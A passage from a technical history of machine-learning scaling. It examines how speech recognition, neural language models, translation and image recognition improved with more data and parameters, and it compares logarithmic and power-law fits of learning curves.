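The network was the same size at every amount of data, so it could have been running out of capacity. Amodei and colleagues expected larger data sets to need larger models, and they tested several sizes on the full training set. Some of these networks used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTM units but simpler, and others used plain recurrent layers.

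| Parameters | Recurrent layers | Word error, regular | Word error, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 million | 3, GRU | 10.59% | 21.38% |
| 38 million | 3, GRU | 9.06% | 17.07% |
| 70 million | 3, GRU | 8.54% | 15.98% |
| 70 million | 7, plain | 8.44% | 15.09% |
| 100 million | 3, GRU | 7.78% | 14.17% |
| 100 million | 7, plain | 7.73% | 13.06% |

The paper's description of this experiment is inconsistent. According to the text, only the size of each layer varied, but the plain networks also had more layers than the GRU networks, including more of the convolutional layers that process the sound first. The table's caption lists approximately 35 million parameters for all the models, which contradicts the sizes in the table. The same number appears in captions for earlier experiments, so it is probably left over from those.

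Comparing only the GRU networks avoids the change of design. Their error on regular speech fell by 27% as they grew from 18 to 100 million parameters, and the last increase in size still helped. The plain networks are more similar to the one in the data experiment, which had 68 million parameters and an error of 8.46%. Trained on the same 12,000 hours, a plain network with 70 million parameters had an error of 8.44%, and one with 100 million had 7.73%. Since the larger network could learn more from the same data, the smaller network's size explains at least part of the flattening.

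The size of that part is uncertain. In the lab's later experiments, two much smaller speech networks stopped improving before 1,000 hours of data. Extending their trend to 68 million parameters gives a plateau near 20,000 hours, not far beyond the end of the table, but a trend through two points is weak evidence. Hestness and colleagues remeasured Deep Speech 2 in 2017 with varying model sizes and reported a power law with a β of 0.30, but they measured character error and did not use a language model.

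The fixed language model may have contributed too. It cut the error of a shallow version of the network by 48% and of a deeper, more accurate version by 36%. If it also helps less as more data improves the network, the error of the two combined falls more slowly than the error of the network alone. Amodei and colleagues did not test this.

### Variety as well as hours

Amodei and colleagues also supposed that the number of "contexts" in the data, meaning different speakers, background noises, surroundings and microphones, matters as much as the number of hours. They suspected that plotting error against the number of speakers would show much larger gains than plotting it against randomly sampled hours, but they could not check because their recordings lacked the necessary labels.

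The guess affects how to read the learning curve. A random 1% of the full set is drawn from thousands of hours of varied material, and probably includes far more voices and rooms than 120 hours recorded in one studio. The table therefore shows the effect of adding more of the same mixture. A team that buys another thousand hours from its existing speakers may gain less than the curve suggests, and a team that adds new accents may gain more, at least on speech with those accents.

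### Comparison with human transcribers

Human error rates are another way to judge how much of the remaining error is irreducible. Amodei and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe the test recordings. Two workers transcribed each clip, listening as often as they liked, and the better of the two transcripts counted as the human result.

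| Test | Deep Speech 2 | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| News read aloud, 1992 set | 3.60% | 5.03% |
| News read aloud, 1993 set | 4.98% | 8.08% |
| Audiobooks, clearer recordings | 5.33% | 5.83% |
| Audiobooks, harder recordings | 13.25% | 12.69% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55% | 4.85% |
| Indian accents | 22.44% | 22.15% |
| Real background noise | 21.79% | 11.84% |

The 100-million-parameter version of the network beat the workers on three of the four sets of read speech but was still far behind them on noisy speech. Amodei and colleagues suspected that a general-purpose system had little room for further improvement on clean read speech. They concluded that a single system that outperforms people in most situations was "imminently achievable".

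The third ICML reviewer found the comparison unconvincing. Richard Lippmann had reported in 1997 that human listeners get 1% to 2% of the words wrong on tests of read news, and less than 0.5% when a committee transcribes. The paid workers got 5% to 8% wrong on such material, so their error rates may have reflected hurried typing more than human hearing. By Lippmann's figures, the network still made roughly two to five times as many mistakes as a careful listener.

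Later results support the reviewer. *OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) lists several recognisers with error rates between 1.5% and 2.3% on the clearer audiobook recordings, where Deep Speech 2 had 5.33% and the workers 5.83%. The regular test set in the data experiment was different and private, but it also consisted mainly of read speech, so an irreducible error of 5.6% on it now looks unlikely.

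### What larger training sets showed

Nobody has published results for the same 68-million-parameter network on 120,000 hours of speech, so the forecasts of 5.2% and 6.6% have not been tested directly. But later teams trained other fixed-size networks on far more speech.

The closest counterpart to the Baidu table comes from Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 speech recogniser. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained the medium-sized version, which has about 770 million parameters, on samples of a multilingual dataset. The English error is an average over 12 test sets, and the hours of training audio include all languages.

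| Hours of training speech | Word error, English | Word error, many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The English curve flattens sharply. The first doubling of the data cut the error by 36%, the fourth by 11%, and the final increase, by a factor of 12.5, by only 9%. If the 40% rule from Deep Speech 2 had held over the final increase, the error would have fallen to about 6.2%. Whisper's error rates are not comparable with Baidu's, because its tests include much harder recordings, but the curve has the shape of one that levels off at a minimum error.

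Radford and colleagues suggested that the networks may have been too small or trained too briefly for so much data, or that speech recognition may have been nearing the limit of what more data could do. For English, they also suspected that the system was approaching human accuracy. On 25 recordings, purely human professional transcription services were better than Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point.

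The multilingual results suggest that the flattening came from the network or its training, at least outside English. The error followed a power law up to 54,486 hours, with an implied β of about 0.34. Extending that power law to the full collection predicts an error of about 16%, but the measured error was 29.2%. A recogniser that gets more than a quarter of the words wrong is unlikely to be close to the limits of human hearing.

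In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) trained a 74-million-parameter model, almost the same size as Baidu's, on between 50,000 and 1 million hours of English. Increasing the data twentyfold lowered the average error on 14 tests by only 2.1 percentage points, with no gain over most of the middle of the range. The researchers named the model's small size as one possible cause of this plateau. A 244-million-parameter model trained on 440,000 hours had an average error of 13.8%, compared with 16.6% for the 74-million-parameter model trained on the same amount. Roughly tripling the parameters therefore lowered the error more than increasing the data twentyfold did.

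Unlike Baidu, they processed the same total amount of audio in every run, so smaller training sets were repeated more often. Baidu usually trained longer on larger sets, so the 40% rule combines the effects of more data and longer training.

The 74-million-parameter model also had a lower error on the clearer audiobook recordings than Baidu's 100-million-parameter network, 3.7% against 5.33%, so parameter count alone does not determine where a curve flattens. The smaller model used the newer Transformer architecture and was trained on far more speech.

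Transcript quality mattered at least as much as quantity. Ngo and colleagues used an even smaller model to compare 2 million hours of web audio with the 909,000 hours left after removing recordings whose transcripts did not match the speech. Removing those recordings cut the average error from 37.2% to 20.7%.

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing the guess about contexts. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 11,250 to 180,000 hours of speech in 150 languages, all from one mixture of sources. Most languages improved, but some soon stopped improving and a few got worse. Then they added 180,000 hours from YouTube, a new source. Several languages that had levelled off, among them Korean, Polish and Dutch, improved greatly. This last step changed both the amount and the variety of the data, so it does not show the effect of variety alone, but earlier doublings without new sources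 had done little for these languages.

Enlarging the model from 250 million to 9 billion parameters, with the data held fixed, also lowered the average English error on six tests from 12.1% to 6.3%. On the clearer audiobook recordings, doubling it to 18 billion made no difference to the error (1.9% and 2.0%), as one would expect near a floor set by the task or its labels.

In languages with less training data, adding more was still steadily reducing error in 2026. *Monsoon* (2026) reports on a medium-sized Whisper model trained further on Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. As the data grew from 1,000 hours to the full collection of about 3,500 hours per language, error fell by 21% to 25% on one group of tests and by 11% to 14% on another, and no curve had flattened. The 40% rule predicts a drop of 24% for that increase, which fits the first group well but is about twice the drop in the second.

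Other recent results vary with the model. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares pretrained recognisers on six languages. One improved by only 0.7 percentage points between 150 and 450 hours, while another kept improving up to 300 hours on five of the languages but got worse on Swahili. In *GSLM2* (2026), a study of models that learn language directly from sound, error follows a power law in training hours with a β between 0.04 and 0.06, so ten times the speech removes only about 9% to 13% of the error. The 40% reduction that Baidu measured in 2015 was specific to one network, mixture of recordings and range of hours.

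## 2013 to 2017: larger neural language models

Unlike speech recognisers, language models need no transcripts, so researchers could train them on billions of words. Computing time was the constraint, because training a large recurrent network takes days or weeks, while counting word sequences for an n-gram model takes hours. N-gram models still dominated in the early 2010s.

Tomas Mikolov and others had revived recurrent networks for this task in 2010. Their paper, *Recurrent neural network based language model*, already advised using a larger internal state for larger amounts of text. In *Large scale hierarchical neural network language models*, Kuo, Arısoy and colleagues (2012) measured how much speech recognition improved as they enlarged a simpler kind of neural language model and its training data, and noted that training could take a very long time. In the Cambridge talk *Will recurrent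 neural network language models scale?*, Robinson (2014) asked whether recurrent networks would keep their lead over n-gram models or whether another "neural net winter" lay ahead.

### Why small corpora hid the benefit of size

Much research at the time used the Penn Treebank, which has about 930,000 words of *Wall Street Journal* text for training. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2013) trained a network on it with about 54 million parameters, or about 58 per training word. A second network, which predicted single characters, had 4.3 million parameters. Both overfitted, meaning they learned peculiarities of the training text that did not recur in new text. Graves could not tell whether the smaller network would have benefited from more parameters.

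Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, showed that overfitting could hide the benefit of a larger network. Without dropout, their best LSTM on this corpus had only 200 units (values in the network's internal state) in each of its two layers and reached a perplexity of 114.5. Larger ones overfitted and did worse. Dropout sets a random share of the signals inside a network to zero during training, so that the network can't rely on any one of them. With it, a network with 650 units per layer reached 82.7 and one with 1,500 reached 78.4.

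More text can have a similar effect. Hwang and Sung (2016), in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained two sizes of the same network design on two corpora, without dropout or similar regularization. On 37 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, using about four times as many parameters lowered perplexity by 6%, from 73.6 to 69.2. On 800 million words of mixed news, almost the same increase lowered it by 27%, from 83.3 to 60.7. The perplexities are not comparable between corpora because the texts differ, but the larger network helped far more on the larger corpus.

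### The One Billion Word Benchmark

The larger corpus in that comparison was public. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) built it from freely available news text and described it in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*. They removed duplicate sentences, which cut the text from 2.9 billion words to 829 million, and fixed a vocabulary of 793,471 words and a test set of about 160,000 words. The shared text and vocabulary let different groups compare their perplexities directly. The corpus was nearly a thousand times larger than the Penn Treebank. Chelba and colleagues chose this size as a compromise between relevance to real applications and ease of use.

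The benchmark's sentences are shuffled, so a model cannot use the previous sentence to predict the next. The benchmark therefore does not test long memory, which is one of the things a larger network might be good at.

Chelba and colleagues' best n-gram model, a 5-gram, had a perplexity of 67.6. Recurrent networks with 256, 512 and 1,024 units reached 58.3, 54.5 and 51.3, so each doubling of the units lowered perplexity by 6% or 7%. Training took 60, 120 and 240 hours. They combined each network with a second model that used sequences of up to nine words, and gave the size of each combination as 20 billion parameters. Most of these parameters were in the second model, so the total did not reflect the fourfold increase in the network's units.

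### Cantab Research: networks against n-grams

A year after the talk, Robinson's company, Cantab Research, published its answer in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (Williams, Prasad and colleagues, 2015). The team collected 8 billion words from news, Wikipedia and broadcast transcripts. They tested their models on transcripts of TED talks to make sure that no test sentence had appeared in training.

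Williams and colleagues trained 5-gram models on random portions of this text and extrapolated the resulting curve. Beyond a trillion words, the extrapolated perplexity fell by less than 6% for each tenfold increase in data and approached about 73. They described the fitted curve as exponential, but a curve exponential in the number of words would be completely flat by a trillion. They probably meant exponential in the logarithm of the number of words, which is a power law with a floor of about 73.

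They called 73 a "hard limit" for 5-gram models on this test. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, since their text ended at 8 billion words and the extrapolation had to cover more than a hundredfold increase just to reach a trillion. The lowest mark on the plot's vertical axis is 100, well above the supposed limit.

The largest recurrent network that Williams and colleagues trained had 8,192 units and 886 million parameters. After training on only one billion words, it reached a perplexity of 57.5, which was 48% lower than a 5-gram model achieved with the same data and about twice the parameters. The comparison with the 5-gram limit of 73 is less direct because the billion words had been selected for their resemblance to TED talks, while the 5-gram curve came from randomly selected text. Williams and colleagues estimated that such selection might lower the 5-gram limit by another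 15%, to about 62, which is still above 57.5.

Networks of six sizes were trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, each with a vocabulary of 64,000 words. Each network's predictions were mixed with those of a 5-gram model, which covered the remaining words and had a perplexity of 66.9 on its own.

| Units | Total parameters | Parameters outside the word tables | Perplexity, with the 5-gram model |
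|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16.4 million | 0.016 million | 60.8 |
| 256 | 32.8 million | 0.066 million | 57.3 |
| 512 | 65.8 million | 0.26 million | 53.2 |
| 1,024 | 132 million | 1.0 million | 48.9 |
| 2,048 | 266 million | 4.2 million | 45.2 |
| 4,096 | 541 million | 16.8 million | 42.4 |

Each doubling lowered perplexity by 6% to 8%, with no clear sign of a limit. The smallest network took six hours to train and the largest two weeks.

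The third column follows from the network's design. A word-level network has two large tables, each with a row of numbers for every word in the vocabulary. It uses one to read the current word and the other to score every candidate for the next. With n units and 64,000 words, this gives

parameters = 2·64,000·n + n²

The first term is the number of parameters in the word tables, and the second is the number of connections that carry the internal state from one word to the next. The formula reproduces all six published totals. Even in the largest network, the tables hold 97% of the parameters. The total grew 33-fold across the series, but the second term grew about a thousandfold.

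The apparent scaling law depends on which parameters are counted. A power law through the first and last perplexities has an exponent of about 0.10 against total parameters and 0.05 against the parameters outside the tables. Neither exponent reflects the networks alone, because every result also includes the 5-gram model, which probably helps the weakest networks most.

Williams and colleagues also reported a "near linear reduction in log perplexity with log training words" as the number of units grew. This trend must concern network size, although the wording refers to the amount of data, because the figure they cite shows networks from 128 to 8,192 units, all trained on the same billion words. A straight line here means that the loss falls by a constant amount each time the network doubles in size, so the trend isn't a power law in the loss. On the benchmark, each doubling reduced the loss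 by 0.06 to 0.08 nats.

They did vary the data in a separate experiment, where a network with 2,048 units stopped improving at 4 billion words of randomly chosen text. They suggested using a larger network, which agrees with what the Baidu team later saw in speech. But they had trained their larger networks for the TED test on one billion words, so they did not show that a larger network would keep improving beyond 4 billion.

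The lower perplexity was accompanied by better speech recognition. When the 8,192-unit networks were used to help choose between a speech recogniser's candidate transcripts, the word error rate was on average 18% lower than with the n-gram model alone.

### Google: "Size Matters"

In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) used the same benchmark with far more computing power, up to 32 GPUs for three weeks. One part of their analysis is titled "Size Matters". They argued that research on the Penn Treebank was mostly about overfitting, and that many ideas that work on small corpora fail on large ones.

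The total sizes of these networks show little of this growth. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) later listed the sizes of four of them, excluding the word tables.

| LSTM network | Total parameters | Outside the word tables | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 units | 0.82 billion | 2.4 million | 54.1 |
| 1,024 units | 0.82 billion | 4.7 million | 48.2 |
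| 2,048 units | 0.83 billion | 9.4 million | 43.7 |
| 8,192 units, no dropout | 3.3 billion | not given | 37.9 |
| 8,192 units, 50% dropout | 3.3 billion | not given | 32.2 |
| Two layers of 8,192 units | 1.8 billion | 151 million | 30.6 |
| The same, reading words by their spelling | 1.04 billion | about 220 million | 30.0 |

The first three networks compress their internal state to 512 numbers before passing it on, regardless of how many units they have. Each row of the word tables therefore has 512 numbers, and the two tables, each covering 793,471 words, hold about 813 million numbers together. Across the three networks, the part outside the tables quadrupled in size and perplexity fell by 19%, while the total number of parameters rose by about 1%.

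A plot of perplexity against total parameters would show an almost vertical drop for these three networks, but the larger networks would be in the wrong order, with 3.3 billion parameters worse than 1.8 billion, and 1.8 billion slightly worse than 1.04 billion. A plain recurrent network in *BlackOut* (2015) is an even clearer case. It had 2,048 units, a vocabulary of a million words, and 4.1 billion parameters, nearly all of them in its word tables. Jozefowicz and colleagues listed its perplexity on the benchmark as 68.3, slightly worse than the 5-gram model. Later studies such as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) leave the word tables out of the parameter count.

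Hwang and Sung's character-level networks avoid the problem because they have no word tables. Their larger network, with 35 million parameters, beat the 1.76-billion-parameter 5-gram model on the benchmark, with a perplexity of 60.7 against 67.6. Hwang and Sung expected bigger networks to do better still, but training took weeks, which limited them to two sizes.

The three smallest LSTMs in the Google study show the effect of size most clearly, because they share a design, a dropout level (10%) and a training set. Each doubling of the number of units lowered perplexity by 9% to 11%. The models with more than 2,048 units also differed in other ways.

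Dropout alone lowered the perplexity of the one-layer network with 8,192 units by 15%, from 37.9 to 32.2. Going from 2,048 units with light dropout to 8,192 without any had lowered perplexity by only 13%. Jozefowicz and colleagues were surprised that even the 2,048-unit network could overfit the billion-word corpus if they trained it long enough. The larger corpus had reduced the overfitting that made the Penn Treebank misleading, but had not eliminated it.

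Plain recurrent networks had perplexities about 5 points worse than LSTMs of comparable size, a difference similar to the gain from doubling the size of the smaller LSTMs. Between 10 passes through the data and the end of training, the 2,048-unit network's perplexity fell from 45.0 to 43.7, while the larger two-layer network's fell from 34.7 to 30.6. Comparing them after 10 passes would therefore have understated the benefit of the larger network.

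The best single model lowered the single-model perplexity record from 51.3 to 30.0. Averaging ten LSTMs reduced perplexity to 26.1, and adding a model built on word-sequence counts reduced it to 23.7. Jozefowicz and colleagues credited the improvement to size, dropout, network design and a way to train with a huge vocabulary using less computation. They stopped at the largest networks that would fit in a GPU's memory. They fitted no scaling law and always trained on the full corpus, so β can't be estimated from their results. Hestness and colleagues published the first exponents for this benchmark in December 2017.

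### More parameters without more computing

An ordinary network uses every parameter to process every word, so doubling both the network and the training text roughly quadruples the computation needed for training. Shazeer and colleagues, also at Google, wanted to add parameters without this extra computation. They placed a "mixture of experts" between two LSTM layers. The experts are small networks with about a million parameters each, and another small network, the gate, selects which experts process each word.

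The gate gives every expert a score, adds some random noise and keeps only the highest scores. It turns these into weights that add up to 1 and sets all the other weights to zero. The output is the weighted sum

y = Σ G_i(x)·E_i(x)

where x is the input, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and G_i(x) is its weight. The computer can skip every expert with a weight of zero. In the language models, four experts processed each word, whether there were 4 to choose from or 131,072. Most of them cost memory but very little calculation.

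Without a correction, the gate tends to select the same few experts. Those experts train on more examples, improve faster and are then selected even more often. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use. In a test with 256 experts, the penalty lowered perplexity from 39.8 to about 35.6. Without it, the busiest expert handled about 18 times the average load.

The team kept the calculation per word nearly constant, at 8 to 10 million multiplications, and varied the number of experts. They used the One Billion Word Benchmark and over 100 billion words of Google News text. The table gives perplexity after 10 passes through the benchmark, and after 10 billion and 100 billion words of a single pass through the news text. The first row shows results for an ordinary LSTM network with the same amount of calculation.

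| Parameters outside the word tables | Benchmark | News, 10 billion words | News, 100 billion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million, no experts | 46.0 | 54.5 | 47.0 |
| 38 million | 39.7 | 48.5 | 40.4 |
| 273 million | 36.0 | 42.8 | 35.3 |
| 1.1 billion | 34.6 | 40.3 | 32.7 |
| 4.3 billion | 34.1 | 38.9 | 30.9 |
| 17 billion | not tested | 38.2 | 29.7 |
| 69 billion | not tested | 38.2 | 28.9 |
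| 138 billion | not tested | 39.8 | 29.2 |

On the benchmark, the gains from adding parameters had become small by about one billion parameters. Shazeer and colleagues guessed that larger models would be worthwhile with more text, and the news results support this guess. Perplexity stopped falling at 17 billion parameters with 10 billion words of text, and at 69 billion parameters with 100 billion words. Using ten times as much text lowered perplexity by 14% for the ordinary network and by 24% for the 69-billion-parameter model.

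The largest model was worse in both cases. Shazeer and colleagues suggested that it might be too sparse, with each word using too small a share of the network. A shortage of examples for each expert would produce the same result. With 100 billion words, four experts per word and 131,072 experts, the average expert trains on about 3 million words, compared with 6 million in the model with half as many experts. With 10 billion words, the gains stopped as the average fell from 2.4 million to 0.6 million. These are small training sets for experts with a million parameters each.

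Adding parameters as experts also lowered perplexity less than adding them to an ordinary network. On 100 billion words, the first step in the table lowered perplexity by about 7% per doubling of parameters, but the step from 17 to 69 billion parameters lowered it by only about 1.4% per doubling. At a fixed number of parameters, more calculation lowered perplexity. Three models with about 4.3 billion parameters used 9, 34 and 143 million multiplications per word and had perplexities of 34.1, 31.3 and 28.0 on the benchmark. When both had made 10 passes over the training data, the model with the fewest multiplications slightly outperformed the best earlier network, 34.1 against 34.7, with 6% of the calculation.

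Williams and colleagues at Cantab believed that recurrent networks now beat 5-gram models "for any amount of training data". But when Shazeer and colleagues at Google increased the news text for a 5-gram model from 13 to 130 billion words, its perplexity fell from 67.1 to 45.3, slightly below the ordinary LSTM network's 47.0. The 5-gram model had 30% more text than the network, but the network had only 8.4 million parameters outside its word tables, and more text alone did not keep the network ahead. The Google test text came from the same source as the training text, so the steep fall also suggests that the levelling off in the TED experiment partly reflected a mismatch between news text and spoken talks.

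Translation gave similar results. A single model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained on twelve language pairs, had a perplexity 19% lower than an earlier model with 278 million. It translated better in eleven of the pairs but worse from English to Korean. Shazeer and colleagues attributed this to overtraining, because the model had seen a small number of examples for the rarer pairs many times.

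They stated their goal as "to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion-word corpus", and thought that more hardware should make it possible. The newsletter Import AI reported in *Issue 27* (January 2017) that the research pointed the way to neural networks a thousand times the size of those then in use. They did not derive the goal by extrapolating from a fitted curve. Their results at 138 billion parameters showed that the amount of text had to grow with the model. Researchers later pursued the goal, and the bibliography *‘MoE NN’ tag* includes *Switch Transformers*, a 2021 paper whose subtitle refers to trillion-parameter models.

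### What a doubling was worth

In all of these studies, larger networks predicted text better, at least until the data ran short, but the benefit varied widely. The next table converts the results to a common measure, the fall in perplexity for each doubling of the parameters outside the word tables.

| Study | Range of parameters | Fall per doubling | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 16,000 to 17 million | 3% to 4% | Plain recurrent networks, mixed with a 5-gram model |
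| Jozefowicz and colleagues | 2.4 to 9.4 million | 9% to 11% | LSTMs with equal dropout |
| Hwang and Sung | 9 to 35 million | 15% | Character-level LSTMs, no dropout |
| Shazeer and colleagues | 8.4 million to 69 billion | 7%, shrinking to 1.4% | Experts added, calculation nearly fixed, 100 billion words |

The first three rows come from the same benchmark, yet the rates differ by up to a factor of five. The range of sizes, the design and the 5-gram model each account for some of the difference, but the published results are not enough to separate their effects. *A Study on Neural Network Language Modeling*, a survey from August 2017, criticized the field for producing results that were not comparable, because research groups used different set-ups and often tested several techniques at once. It also said that most researchers pursued the best score and rarely studied the limits of their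 models.

Researchers varied the amount of data even less often than model size. Williams and colleagues varied it for a network of one size. Shazeer and colleagues came closest to a full experiment by training eight sizes of model on two amounts of text, but two points can't test the shape of a learning curve or give a reliable exponent for how the best model size grows with data. With 10 billion words, the models with 17 and 69 billion parameters tied for the lowest perplexity, and with 100 billion words the larger of the two had the lowest. The best size may therefore have grown fourfold for ten times the text, or hardly at all.

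## 2017: translation, images and the choice between a logarithm and a power law

Two studies from the summer of 2017, one on translation and one on image recognition, found that scores kept rising with more training data. Researchers in these fields tended to describe such gains as logarithmic, with a fixed number of points added for every doubling of the data. Amodei and colleagues had instead reported a power law, in which error falls by a fixed percentage each time the data grows by a given factor. The two descriptions can fit the same measurements and still give very different forecasts.

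### Translation: two curves that cross

Neural networks were replacing phrase-based translation in 2017. A phrase-based system stores translations of short word sequences, combines them and uses an n-gram language model to select a fluent result. Neural systems were scoring higher on public benchmarks, but groups with little training text had reported poor results. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared both methods on 386 million words of English paired with Spanish translations. They trained on 1/1024 of this text, then repeatedly doubled the amount until they used all of it. They also tested the phrase-based system with a much larger language model, built from about 2 billion words. They measured translation quality in BLEU, where higher is better.

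| English words | Neural | Phrase-based | Phrase-based, large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 million | 14.7 | 21.2 | 26.2 |
| 12 million | 22.4 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 24 million | 25.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| 96 million | 29.2 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| 193 million | 30.3 | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| 386 million | 31.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

The neural system overtook the plain phrase-based one at about 15 million words, but needed more than 96 million to overtake the version with the large language model. Over the whole range it gained 29.5 points, compared with 12.2 for the plain phrase-based system. But it started so low that any test on a few million words would have favoured the older method. Given a headline about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election, the neural system trained on the smallest share of the text produced fluent Spanish about a coordinating body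 and self-determination. With 1/64 of the text, its translation was nearly right but wrongly described the strategy as Syrian.

Koehn and Knowles recalled from earlier work that each doubling of the data gives a phrase-based system a fixed increase in BLEU. Their own results follow that rule only loosely. The plain phrase-based system gained 1.6 points per doubling over the first three doublings and 0.8 over the last three. The neural system's gains shrank faster, from 5.6 points at the first doubling to 0.8 at the last, the same as the phrase-based system's gain at that doubling.

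Part of the early steepness came from the training settings. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that Koehn and Knowles had used settings typical of large data sets even on small ones. They repeated the comparison on German and English transcripts of TED talks. With a newer network design, a smaller vocabulary of word pieces, smaller batches and more dropout, the neural system did better at every size they tested.

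| System | 100,000 words | 3.2 million words | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 | 2.1 |
| Neural, settings close to those of 2017 | 0.0 | 25.7 | 5.1 |
| Neural, tuned for little data | 16.6 | 32.8 | 3.2 |

The tuned system still learned faster than the phrase-based one, but by a much smaller margin than the untuned one did. A team that keeps its settings fixed while the data grows therefore measures both the benefit of the extra data and how badly the settings suited the small data sets.

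Today's large language models learn most of their translation ability from ordinary text, and training them on more sentence pairs can make their translations worse. *Salute the Classic* (2024) reports what happened when Llama 2, an openly available language model, was trained further on German-English sentence pairs. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 43.6 after 10,000 pairs, 42.5 after 100,000 and 40.0 after 10 million. The extra pairs may have disrupted what the model had already learned. Sentence pairs made up nearly all of a translation system's training data in 2017 but are a tiny part of Llama 2's, so the number of pairs approximates total training data only in the 2017 curve.

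### Images: 300 million loose labels

The standard training set for image recognition was ImageNet, with about 1.2 million hand-labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. Networks had grown much larger since 2012, but the training set had stayed the same size. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) instead used an internal Google collection of 300 million images. Software had labelled these with 18,291 categories, using signals from web pages and users. About 20% of the labels were wrong; for example, the software mixed up tortoises and tortoise-shell glasses.

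The team first trained a 101-layer network to predict these labels, which took two months on 50 GPUs. They then trained it further on the usual smaller data sets for each of four tasks. They compared it with the same network pretrained on ImageNet or, for the classification task, trained on ImageNet alone. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | ImageNet only | 300 million images first | ImageNet, then 300 million |
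|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the main object (ImageNet) | 77.5 | 79.2 | not tested |
| Locating objects (COCO) | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Locating objects (PASCAL VOC) | 76.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| Labelling every pixel | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| Locating people's joints | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

Sun and colleagues repeated the first stage with random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images to see how the gain depended on the amount of data. They tested the resulting models on locating objects and labelling pixels, and concluded that performance "increases logarithmically based on volume of training data size". On a held-out part of COCO, the score rose from 31.9 with 30 million images to 36.8 with 300 million, about 1.5 points per doubling.

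The network trained for four passes over every sample, so ten times the images also meant ten times the training. With the full collection, stopping after 1.3 passes instead of four lowered the score from 36.8 to 35.0. Longer training therefore accounts for some of the measured rise. Label quality also mattered. A network pretrained for many passes on ImageNet's 1.2 million images scored 34.5, while one pretrained on 30 million loosely labelled images scored 31.9, even though both had processed a roughly similar number of images in total.

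The benefit also depended on network size. Moving from ImageNet to the 300 million images raised the COCO score by 1.9 points for a 50-layer network and by 3 points for a 152-layer network. An earlier study by Joulin and others had found that object detection stopped improving at 100 million images, and Sun and colleagues thought its smaller networks were the main reason. They also believed their own figures understated the value of data, because they had based their training settings on experience with a million images and lacked the resources to search for better ones.

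### A fixed number of points or a fixed share of the error

Hestness and colleagues found the Google team's logarithm curious, since their own tests in December 2017 gave power laws for both translation and image classification. A logarithm has the formula

error = a − b·log₁₀(m)

so each tenfold increase in data subtracts b points from the error, where a power law removes a fixed share of it. Suppose a classifier gets 40% of its answers wrong after a million images and 32% after 10 million. A logarithm reads this as a loss of 8 points, and a power law as a loss of one fifth, with a β of about 0.1.

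| Images | Error, logarithm | Error, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 40% |
| 3.2 million | 36% | 35.8% |
| 10 million | 32% | 32% |
| 100 million | 24% | 25.6% |
| 1 billion | 16% | 20.5% |
| 10 billion | 8% | 16.4% |
| 100 billion | 0% | 13.1% |
| 1 trillion | −8% | 10.5% |

Within the first tenfold range, the two curves never differ by much more than 0.2 points, but after three more tenfold increases, one forecast is twice the other. The logarithm eventually predicts a negative error, as Moore's straight lines for speech do.

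How much data it takes to tell the curves apart depends on how far the error falls. Let both pass through an error of e₁ at the small end of the range and e₂ at the large end. Halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, the logarithm gives the ordinary average of the two errors, (e₁ + e₂)/2, and the power law gives √(e₁·e₂). The gap between them is

gap = (√e₁ − √e₂)²/2

If the error falls from 40% to 32%, the gap between the logarithm and the power law is 0.2 percentage points, which variation between training runs can easily hide. If the error halves, from 40% to 20%, the gap is 1.7 points, which careful measurements should detect. At a β of 0.1, the error halves only when the data grows a thousandfold, so distinguishing the two curves requires measurements across about that range, with several points in the middle as well as at the ends.

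The Google measurements covered a thirtyfold range of dataset sizes. As the dataset grew from 30 to 300 million images, the COCO score's shortfall from 100 fell from 68.1 to 63.2. A logarithm and a power law drawn through these two results differ by less than 0.05 points in the middle, and extending both curves down to 10 million images widens the gap to only about 0.1 points. The results are thus consistent with a logarithm but are no reason to prefer it to a power law. A logarithm would eventually pass the 100% limit, but at this rate that would take more than 10²¹ images, so the limit does not help to choose between them.

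Direct comparisons on other kinds of model have mostly favoured the power law. Viering and Loog describe a study in which Frey and Fisher compared a power law with a logarithm and an exponential for decision trees, which classify by a series of simple questions. The power law fitted best on 12 of 14 data sets. But the survey *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) stresses that the formula that fits best does not always predict best.

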